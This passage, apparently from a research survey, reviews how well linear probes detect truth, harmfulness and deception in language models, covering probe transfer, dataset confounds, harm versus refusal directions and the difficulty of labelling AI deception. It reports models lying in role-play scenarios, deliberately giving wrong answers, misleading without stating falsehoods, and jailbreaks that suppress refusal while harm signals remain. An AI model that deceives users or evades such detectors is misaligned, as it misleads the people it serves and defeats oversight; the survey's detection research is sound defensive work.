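| Falsification | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 7 | 21 | 37 |
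| All three types | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 7 | 14 | 29 |

With the wider definition, detection at a 2% false-alarm rate fell from 56.8% to 35.9%, or from 21 transcripts to 14. The definition added only two deceptive transcripts, too few to explain the drop. The drop more likely occurred because the combined detector flags a transcript when any of the three probes crosses its threshold. Three probes raise more false alarms than one, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total down. The probes for concealment and equivocation also relied on synthetic dialogues because real examples were scarce.

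The two extra cases could explain the fall in AUROC. If the detector had ranked both below every honest transcript, they alone would have lowered the AUROC to about 0.93. There are too few cases of concealment and equivocation to tell how well a falsification probe detects them, even if the judge's labels are correct.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that the detectors in an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, often failed when researchers moved them from one type of lie to another, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

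### Rewording true and false statements

Truth datasets make it easier to keep the labels' meaning fixed, because researchers can reword a statement without changing whether it is true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this with four question sets and ten models. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match. For each version they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability.

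On simple statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. The standardised slope was −0.43 for a linear probe. It was much steeper, at −1.76, for a nonlinear probe on MMLU exam questions. Translation lowered the AUROC more than its perplexity would predict.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the statements instead of testing whether an old probe transfers. They found that even new probes had more trouble separating true from false statements when the wording was unusual. Negation was an exception. A nonlinear probe trained on negated statements separated true from false about as well as in the original statements, which suggests that earlier failures on negation came from the training data rather than from missing information in the activations.

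In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested probes on data that differed from the training data in one respect at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: a textbook, a patient's question, a doctor's abbreviated notes and casual internet writing. They trained logistic regression probes on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On new textbook questions, the mean AUROC was 0.775.

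| What changed | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

MedMCQA consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A fall of 0.21 removes about three-quarters of the probe's advantage over chance, although the label still means "medically correct". When Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format without changing the answers, the AUROC barely moved, from 0.561 to 0.559. The combined effects of style and specialty were too small to explain the fall. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues attribute the fall to how the exam writers constructed the questions, most plausibly to how they wrote the wrong answers.

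Errors in MedMCQA's answer key are an unlikely explanation for the probe's drop in AUROC from 0.775. Random errors at a rate of e multiply the distance between AUROC and 0.5 by 1 − 2e, so about 38% of the labels would have to be wrong to account for the whole drop.

Thresholds carried over less well than rankings. For one model, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on writing style.

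### Harder statements and different prompts

How well a truth probe transfers can depend more on the difficulty of the statements than on their subject. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks from facts about cities and from arithmetic, and in all of them defined truth as agreement with the answer key. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of simple statement about cities. But a probe trained on statements that count two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", reached only 0.57 on statements that count five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether those statements were true.

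Poulis and colleagues suggest that a model can check the two-city statements by comparing two facts, while the five-city ones require it to keep count. The harder statements are also longer, and the experiment doesn't separate length from difficulty. Either way, the failure isn't due to a different definition of truth.

Changing the prompt can also change a probe's direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements, even though the statements and labels were the same. The question also changed which probes transferred. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to city facts without the question, but had a mean AUROC of 0.96 with it. The best layer also differed between datasets, and truth became readable earlier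 for simple facts than for arithmetic. Comparing two datasets at a single layer may therefore make them look less alike than they are.

### Successful transfer

Bao and colleagues report much broader transfer. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes worked on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that barely beat chance would pass.

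For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on compound statements and on questions from MMLU and the trivia set TriviaQA. On MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, so a dataset's own labels don't always produce the best probe for it. In a practical test, the model answered 55% of trivia questions correctly. Of the answers that a probe accepted, 64% were correct, which implies that about 20% of those it rejected were correct.

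Bao and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Poulis and colleagues. Both groups found that probes transferred well among simple factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B, and Poulis and colleagues found the failures when they made the statements harder. The medical study also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for larger ones.

The probes transferred to some datasets where "true" had a different meaning. Bao and colleagues tested them on questions about a passage and on summaries of news articles, where an answer counts as true if it agrees with the text provided. An answer that repeats a passage's mistake would therefore count as true even though it is factually false. The probes still performed better than chance, so transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that they use the same definition.

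Shared formatting can also make a probe transfer well. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

### Shared and domain-specific directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) goes further, arguing that models have no universal direction for truth and that each task has its own. Most of its truth probes for different tasks had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, and transfer succeeded only between probes with similar directions.

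In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object that a shared direction may exist even when training on one dataset doesn't find it. As in the example of truth and popularity above, a probe trained on one domain picks up the shared direction plus features specific to that domain. If those features point the opposite way in another domain, the probe can rank that domain's statements backwards, even if "true" means the same thing in both. Training on both domains can cancel those features.

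Ying and colleagues tested this idea on Llama-3.3-70B. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a work of fiction, or by ordinary ethical standards. Probes trained on any one of these five types worked well on the other four. They also built two datasets of lies. In the first, which they call sycophantic lying, a model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the second, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Probes trained on the five types of truth had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on these lies.

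A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a shared direction exists. But finding it took labelled examples from every domain, and Ying and colleagues warn that the probe may still miss new kinds of lies.

They also found directions that work in only one domain. They removed the shared directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. The same model therefore contains both shared and domain-specific directions, and the mix that a probe uses depends on its training data.

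Ying and colleagues also question the use of ordinary cosines to compare probes. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and two probes may differ mainly where there is little variation. They weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Two probes can have a strongly negative ordinary cosine and still rank almost all examples in the same order. For example, probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01 and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is 0.998. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

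The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising given that the second probe in each comparison was trained on the test domain and was almost always right there, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as being right. For comparing probes from two groups of raters, the correlation between the probes' scores is more informative than the angle between their directions.

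Training a base model to be a chat assistant can also weaken transfer. Probes trained on four of the types of truth had AUROCs of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Transfer also depends on the input to the probe. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reduces activations to a few dimensions that distinguish the personas a model can adopt. Probes trained on these dimensions transferred better between datasets than probes trained on the full activations.

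The dishonest-person dataset is unusual because its result depends directly on a disputable label. Ying and colleagues reasoned that a user who asks for false statements expects to get them, so they labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. Another rater could reasonably say that a true statement is never a lie. A probe trained with the original labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Reversing every training label would reverse the probe's direction and raise the AUROC to about 0.72, with no change to the statements or activations. Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on the dishonest-person dataset, and reversing its labels would only change that to about 0.45. The definition of a lie therefore determines which way the first probe ranks statements, but it can't explain why probes trained on ordinary truths do so poorly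 on this dataset.

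## Harmfulness probes trained on different data

Truth datasets usually pair true and false statements of the same form. Harmful prompts rarely come with matching harmless ones, so researchers take the two classes from different datasets. The harmless prompts often come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe trained on these prompts can separate the classes by any difference between the datasets, including topic and phrasing.

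### High accuracy inside a dataset, low accuracy outside it

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last-layer activations of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was always above 98%. The researchers then tested the classifiers on three new datasets. Dolly, like Alpaca, contains ordinary instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests.

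They describe falls in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points, but their detailed results show that accuracy fell much less on Dolly (4 to 21 points) than on the harmful requests (56 to 99 points). Each of these test sets contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench is the share of prompts that the probe flags. The table gives this share for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
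|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions than of HarmBench's harmful requests, which is worse than flagging prompts at random.

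In all seven models, the probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged more of HarmBench than the one trained on ForbiddenQuestions, although both used Alpaca as the harmless class. One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could separate them by grammatical form and then classify HarmBench's commands as harmless.

### What the probes learned

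In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues tried a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences. It was 84% to 100% accurate within the datasets, and usually above 95%. A probe's high accuracy within these datasets is therefore no evidence that it uses anything beyond the wording.

Next, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased them to remove the typical phrasing of harmful instructions, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned phrasing and trigger words instead of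 harm.

The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because these probes classify most unfamiliar text as harmless and would probably have classified harmless paraphrases correctly whatever they had learned. Paraphrasing the harmful prompts would have been a harder test. Accuracy at one threshold also doesn't show how a probe ranks prompts. If every bomb prompt scored above its bread version, AUROC could be high even though the probe flagged both.

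Maruyama and Pace's tests in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* address both points. They computed difference-of-means directions between BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, AUROC was very high even near random initialisation, when the model could not yet have learned anything about harm. By contrast, Bao and colleagues' truth probes were close to chance on a model with random weights. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, AUROC early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but AUROC after instruction training was still high.

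They also compared the harmful prompts from Wang and colleagues with the cleaned versions. The AUROC for separating the two started near chance and tended to rise over training. This suggests that a direction derived from a carelessly matched dataset can capture something about harm in a fully trained model, though the usual held-out AUROC can't measure how much.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. This suggests that the probes failed partly because of their training data, although asking the question also changes the activations.

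### Better-matched examples

XSTest has 450 prompts, and alarming words appear in both the harmless and the harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 for logistic regression probes trained on XSTest and tested on kinds of prompt held out of training. The best text-only classifier reached 0.73, so the probes used more than the wording.

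Much of that advantage disappeared on another dataset, OR-Bench. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.84 (Qwen2.5-32B), compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught 19% to 34% of the prompts that OR-Bench calls toxic.

Some of the fall could come from the labels. XSTest's labels reflect its creators' judgment of which requests a "well-calibrated" model should refuse, whereas OR-Bench's come from a moderation process, so the two may label similar requests differently. The Llama probe flagged 35% of the 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that OR-Bench labels safe. If careful raters decided that a tenth of the 1,319 were harmful, and the probe had flagged all of that tenth, its false-alarm rate would fall to 28% with no change to the probe.

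Even in closely matched pairs, the harmless statement can be written in more than one way. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) built two kinds of pairs in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. The first kind pairs "Women are too emotional to lead" with "Women are effective leaders in many fields", while the second only inserts "not" into the harmful statement. A probe could separate the statements in the first kind by whether they praise or criticise a group, but that would work less well on the second kind, where most of the words are the same.

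### One direction for 55 harms

If harmfulness is one property, probes for different kinds of harm should have similar directions. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe to separate 10 harmful prompts from 10 Alpaca prompts, using the activations at every token. Mean test accuracy was 90%.

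They compared the 55 directions using singular value decomposition, which finds the single direction that accounts for the largest share of a set of vectors' total squared length. In every layer but one, this direction accounted for at least 95%. They give no table of cosines, but if the 55 vectors are equally long, a 95% share implies a typical cosine of about 0.95 between two of them, or an angle of about 18 degrees.

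The shared harmless class could produce much of this similarity. Let c be the mean activation of all the harmful prompts, s the mean of the Alpaca prompts, and d_k the difference between category k's mean and c. A difference-of-means direction for category k would be

θ_k = (c − s) + d_k

The first part is the same for every category and includes every difference in style between the harmful dataset and Alpaca. Suppose the first part has length 4 and the d_k have length 1, all at right angles to it and to one another. The cosine between any two categories' directions is then 16/17, or about 0.94, so the categories would look almost identical even though their d_k have nothing in common. Shah and colleagues fitted their probes by a different method, but a shared harmless class should affect it in a similar way.

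Some of their other results fit this explanation. The ten highest-scoring words for the weapons probe at one layer and the ten for the data-theft probe at another had nine words in common, including "Talal", "Halifax" and "the". When they grouped the directions by similarity, the groups did not match the dataset's broader categories of harm.

New probes were still about 87% accurate after each original probe's direction was removed from the activations, so one direction does not contain all the information.

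Shah and colleagues tested the probes on outside data, using 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school mathematics problems, and flagged a prompt if any of the 55 probes did. Mean accuracy across layers was 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The probes classified most of the mathematics problems as harmless, though these are an easy test of false alarms, and missed many harmful requests in the early and late layers. In a separate check, the probes gave high harm scores to the word "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's "cooking weapons" and to "threat" in a weather report.

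Maruyama and Pace found more variety among the directions than Shah and colleagues did, using 1,000 prompts for each of seven BeaverTails categories. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs were fairly close together. The direction for privacy violations was the furthest from the others, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between. The two results are compatible because Shah and colleagues' measure mostly reflects what the categories have in common. But much of this arrangement was already present in the untrained model, so it partly reflects the vocabulary of each category.

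### Three datasets, two very different scores

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained the same kind of probe on three harm datasets. The probe is a six-layer neural network, so it has no single direction, and it takes the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B as input. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful examples that the probe flags):

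F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Dataset | Approximate size | What the label judges | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, direct requests only | 100,000 | prompt | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 364,000 | reply | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 26,000 | prompt | 83.5% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, since BeaverTails is the largest dataset and has the lowest score. A mismatch between labels and inputs might explain part of it. BeaverTails labels apply to the answers to questions, but Khatri and colleagues describe giving the model prompts. If they left out the answers, the probe had to classify a question the same way every time it appeared. For a question with six unsafe answers and four safe ones, it could be right at most six times out of ten. This mismatch can't explain the AEGIS 2.0 score, because the labels there apply to the prompts.

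The examples in BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0 may be harder, or their labels may be noisier. Khatri and colleagues do not report who labelled each dataset or how often the labellers agreed. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and a fraction e of each class has the wrong label. A detector that made no mistakes would then have an F1 of 1 − e. For label noise alone to explain the BeaverTails score, about 17% of the labels would have to be wrong.

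Results for much larger classifiers don't settle whether noisy labels limit scores on BeaverTails, because hard examples could also limit every classifier's score. The best classifier that Khatri and colleagues list for the dataset scores 89.9%, and GPT-4 scores 86.1%. The 99% on WildJailbreak may be inflated. Khatri and colleagues did not compare their probe with a word-counting classifier, which did nearly as well as the probes in Wang and colleagues' within-dataset tests.

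Researchers could separate label noise from difficulty by keeping the test examples fixed and improving only their labels. They could ask twenty raters to judge each example in a random sample, then score the same frozen probe against both the original labels and the new majority labels. If F1 rose from 83% to 98%, the original labels were the problem, but if it barely moved, the examples are hard for the probe. The researchers should separately score any examples that still divide the raters, since those are disputed. Testing the probe only on examples that raters agree on would not separate the two explanations, because those examples are probably easier as well.

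### Harm and refusal

Researchers can label prompts by whether a model refuses them rather than by raters' judgments, but these labels depend on the policy of the model's developer. If a developer trains its model to decline all questions about drug doses, the model's refusals will put harmless medical questions in the "harmful" class. As in the two-group example, the direction of a difference-of-means probe would then shift towards medical subjects.

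The usual training data can't distinguish harm from refusal. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most ordinary ones, so the two labels nearly coincide. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracts the mean activation of 450 Alpaca prompts from that of 450 AdvBench prompts and calls the result a refusal direction. Maruyama and Pace call the same kind of contrast a harmfulness direction.

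To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations on harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused with those on refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the accepted harmful and refused harmless cases tended to cluster by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the instruction, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The same prompts and layers can therefore produce a harm probe or a refusal probe, depending on which token's activations are used.

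Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions. To separate the effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

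The test gives better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless instruction, but models also use the word to refuse. The refusal direction might have pushed the model towards "No" regardless of how it classified the instruction. In replies to a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accept that the refusal direction may work by prompting refusal words directly.

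The difference matters most when a model wrongly refuses or accepts requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. If requests were labeled by whether that model refused them, the harmful ones it accepted would be labeled harmless. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful prompts.

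Later work broadly supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a similar structure in five model families. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing a refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But at the layer used to find that direction, harmless requests that the model refused overlapped with requests it answered. A probe trained there to separate refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones would therefore miss many of the mistaken refusals.

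Zhao and colleagues still needed someone to decide which instructions were harmful. Some of their conflict cases will be plain errors by the model, but in others the dataset's creators and the model's developer may reasonably disagree about whether the request is harmful.

A model's judgment of itself can also serve as the label. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained one probe on whether fine-tuned models behaved harmfully and another on how the models assessed themselves. Within a model, the two probe directions had a cosine similarity near zero, and neither probe reliably predicted the other's label. Yet each probe predicted its own label well on other fine-tuned models, so changing the label affected performance more than changing the model did.

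### A separate definition for each domain

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, start from the view that what counts as "safe" or "unsafe" depends on the domain and language. They fit a separate direction for each domain and language. The labels for finance, for example, follow a different policy from the labels for social media.

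With 500 training examples per domain, a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 of 0.99 in finance and 0.98 on data-protection rules, but 0.80 on messaging platforms and 0.75 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written examples that includes subtle hate speech. Training set size can't explain the gap because it was the same for each domain, but the domains differ in policy, difficulty and possibly label noise.

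The "single direction" in the title means one direction per setting. The main results don't include a test of the finance direction on social media, so they don't show whether the domains share a direction or their definitions require different ones.

Ermellino and colleagues also report causal evidence that models use these directions. They subtracted a multiple α of the probe's direction from the activations of unsafe prompts, and the same probe then classified nearly all of them as safe. However, if the probe's weights are w, the subtraction lowers its score by α|w|, so a large enough α changes the classification from any linear probe, even one that detects punctuation. Zhao and colleagues' steering test is more informative because it measures changes in the model's answers.

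## Audits of how examples come to be called deceptive

Raters can usually judge from a prompt's text whether it is harmful. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers therefore lack examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They argue that nobody can currently test whether probes detect strategic deception, but leave open the possibility that probes can.

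### Three obstacles

One obstacle to labelling examples as deceptive is that misleading behaviour may involve no strategy. A stick insect's body misleads predators without any plan on the insect's part, whereas a poker player bluffs in order to mislead an opponent. Many cases fall in between. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned to produce them when it sees the name.

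Researchers have to see how behaviour changes with circumstances to tell a habit from a plan. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the whining is more likely to be a learned habit. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by varying its prompt, but the label then depends on a series of experiments and not on the transcript alone.

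Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a response is deceptive. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie under pressure, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. The prompt says that there has been an incident nobody else knows about, and that power outages could explain any blips in the security records. The President then asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was "100% secure", which MASK would label dishonest. But it also described snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a scene. If it was writing fiction, the false statement was part of the story, and the model was not lying to the user.

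Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. The larger, newer models found most of them much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious. They also question whether a model would take as real the insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to test their probe, because its prompt tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha.

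An apparent lie may also be an attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of one dataset, the user asks a virology question, says that the correct answer will help them build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter answer. The dataset labels a wrong answer deceptive if the model normally gets the question right. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. It may have been trying to refuse while still giving a letter, though Smith and colleagues allow that it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

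Researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation and label a contradictory statement in another as a lie, but the prompt in the second conversation can change the belief. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and it was very hard to make it drop the claim. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make the claim false but honest.

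These problems are less severe with animals, whose goals are fairly predictable. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can infer from its actions where it believes the food is. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two could explain the same reply.

### How the definition sets the label

The guard scenario shows how much the label depends on the definition. Suppose the President receives one of four replies:

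1. "There has been no breach." The model takes the situation as real and knows about the incident.
2. "There has been no breach." The user has asked the model to play a lying guard in a story.
3. "We have regular power outages, which can cause blips in the records." This is true, and the model says it to hide the incident.
4. "There has been no breach." The prompt has wrongly told the model that nothing happened, and the model believes it.

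| Rule for "deceptive" | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply is false | deceptive | deceptive | honest | deceptive |
| The model believes the reply is false | deceptive | depends on whether fiction counts | honest | honest |
| The model is trying to cause a false belief | deceptive | honest | deceptive | honest |
| The prompt asks for deception | honest | deceptive | honest | honest |

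No two rules label all four replies the same way. Replies 1, 2 and 4 have identical wording, so a rater who sees just the reply can apply only the first rule.

The label can also depend on which part of a reply the rule covers. MASK checks whether a reply contradicts one chosen fact. In one of its scenarios, a church has a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model says yes, so MASK labels the reply honest. But the model also makes up two details: that the rodents stay away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. A language model that judged the whole transcript labelled the reply deceptive.

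Smith and colleagues found low agreement between this judge and MASK's labels. When they read the transcripts, they often agreed with the judge. They note that labeling errors matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie. Using the judge's labels to test probes would create another problem, because the judge would score 100% by definition and no probe could beat it.

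### Misleading answers that are not false

Reply 3 is the kind of deception Berger studied. He opens with the testimony in *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston answered that his company had one for about six months. This was true, but it hid that he had also had personal accounts.

Berger wrote 97 questions, each with three possible answers: one honest, one false, and one misleading but not false. For "What is the diet of a hippopotamus?", the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. The models were told to deceive without lying and given two examples. Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times, and Mistral-7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than guessing would produce.

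He then trained truth probes on about 6,200 other statements labelled true or false, and tested them on all three kinds of answer. He trained and tested one version of the probes on bare statements, and the other on statements that each answered a question in a short dialogue.

| Model | Format | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | statement | 84% | 54% | 23% |
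| Llama-3.1-8B | dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | statement | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | statement | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Adding the question raised detection by 17 to 26 percentage points, even though the training labels still recorded only truth and falsehood. The probes may have learned something about deception in dialogue, but they may also have learned to flag answers that don't fit the question, such as the hippopotamus answer.

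The label determines whether these extra detections count as successes. In the dialogue format, the Llama probe flagged 81 lies, 72 misleading answers and 7 honest ones. Of these 160 flags, 153 (96%) are correct if the label is "deceptive", but only 81 (51%) are correct if it is "false".

Berger presents his results as evidence against Smith and colleagues' claim that a detector of known falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception. But Smith and colleagues also suggest questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its answers. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he had ever held a personal account, he would have had to admit it or lie. This works only if the questioner knows what to ask, since a general question like "Did you respond truthfully?" would have let Bronston say yes without lying.

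### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds, including detecting known falsehoods, and regard all five as useful but none as sufficient alone. Known falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes in that context and deciding whether fiction counts.

Researchers could instead take labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. A probe that detects only deceptive language in the written reasoning would get a perfect score on these labels. Future models may also be able to deceive without writing out a plan.

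Fine-tuning seems to offer more control, because researchers can train a model on documents that assert a false claim and then train it to deny that claim. They still have to check that the model came to believe the claim, using the same methods they use on any other model. Smith and colleagues cite work showing that such training sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible.

When AI agents carry out tasks, researchers can compare what the agents do with what they say. An agent that deletes a file and then denies it provides better evidence of deception than two conflicting answers in a chat. But ordinary tasks also allow more innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks.

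Probes trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody could show it without confirmed examples of strategic deception. They propose one test that needs no labels for individual statements, in which models play a game that rewards lying and one player has access to the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more often. A detector could still pass this test without detecting lies if it recognised players' roles, since some roles call for more lying than others.

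### Labels from the model's beliefs

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give the most substantial reply to these objections. They set aside intent and try to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements the model believes are false. This definition covers true statements that the model mistakenly believes are false, but not misleading statements it believes are true.

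They accept three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief. The conversation may establish the fact, for example through a tool's output. The model may give the same answer consistently when nothing pressures it to say otherwise. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

The FIBS training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and its labels rely mainly on evidence in the transcript. In a typical example, a model gives an honest or dishonest answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the model says yes or no. The transcript shows whether that reply is false. The researchers who built FIBS estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, judged against the verdicts of the language model Claude Fable 5. They gave Claude a definition similar to their own, so the estimate shows only that they applied the definition consistently, and other researchers might still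 reject it.

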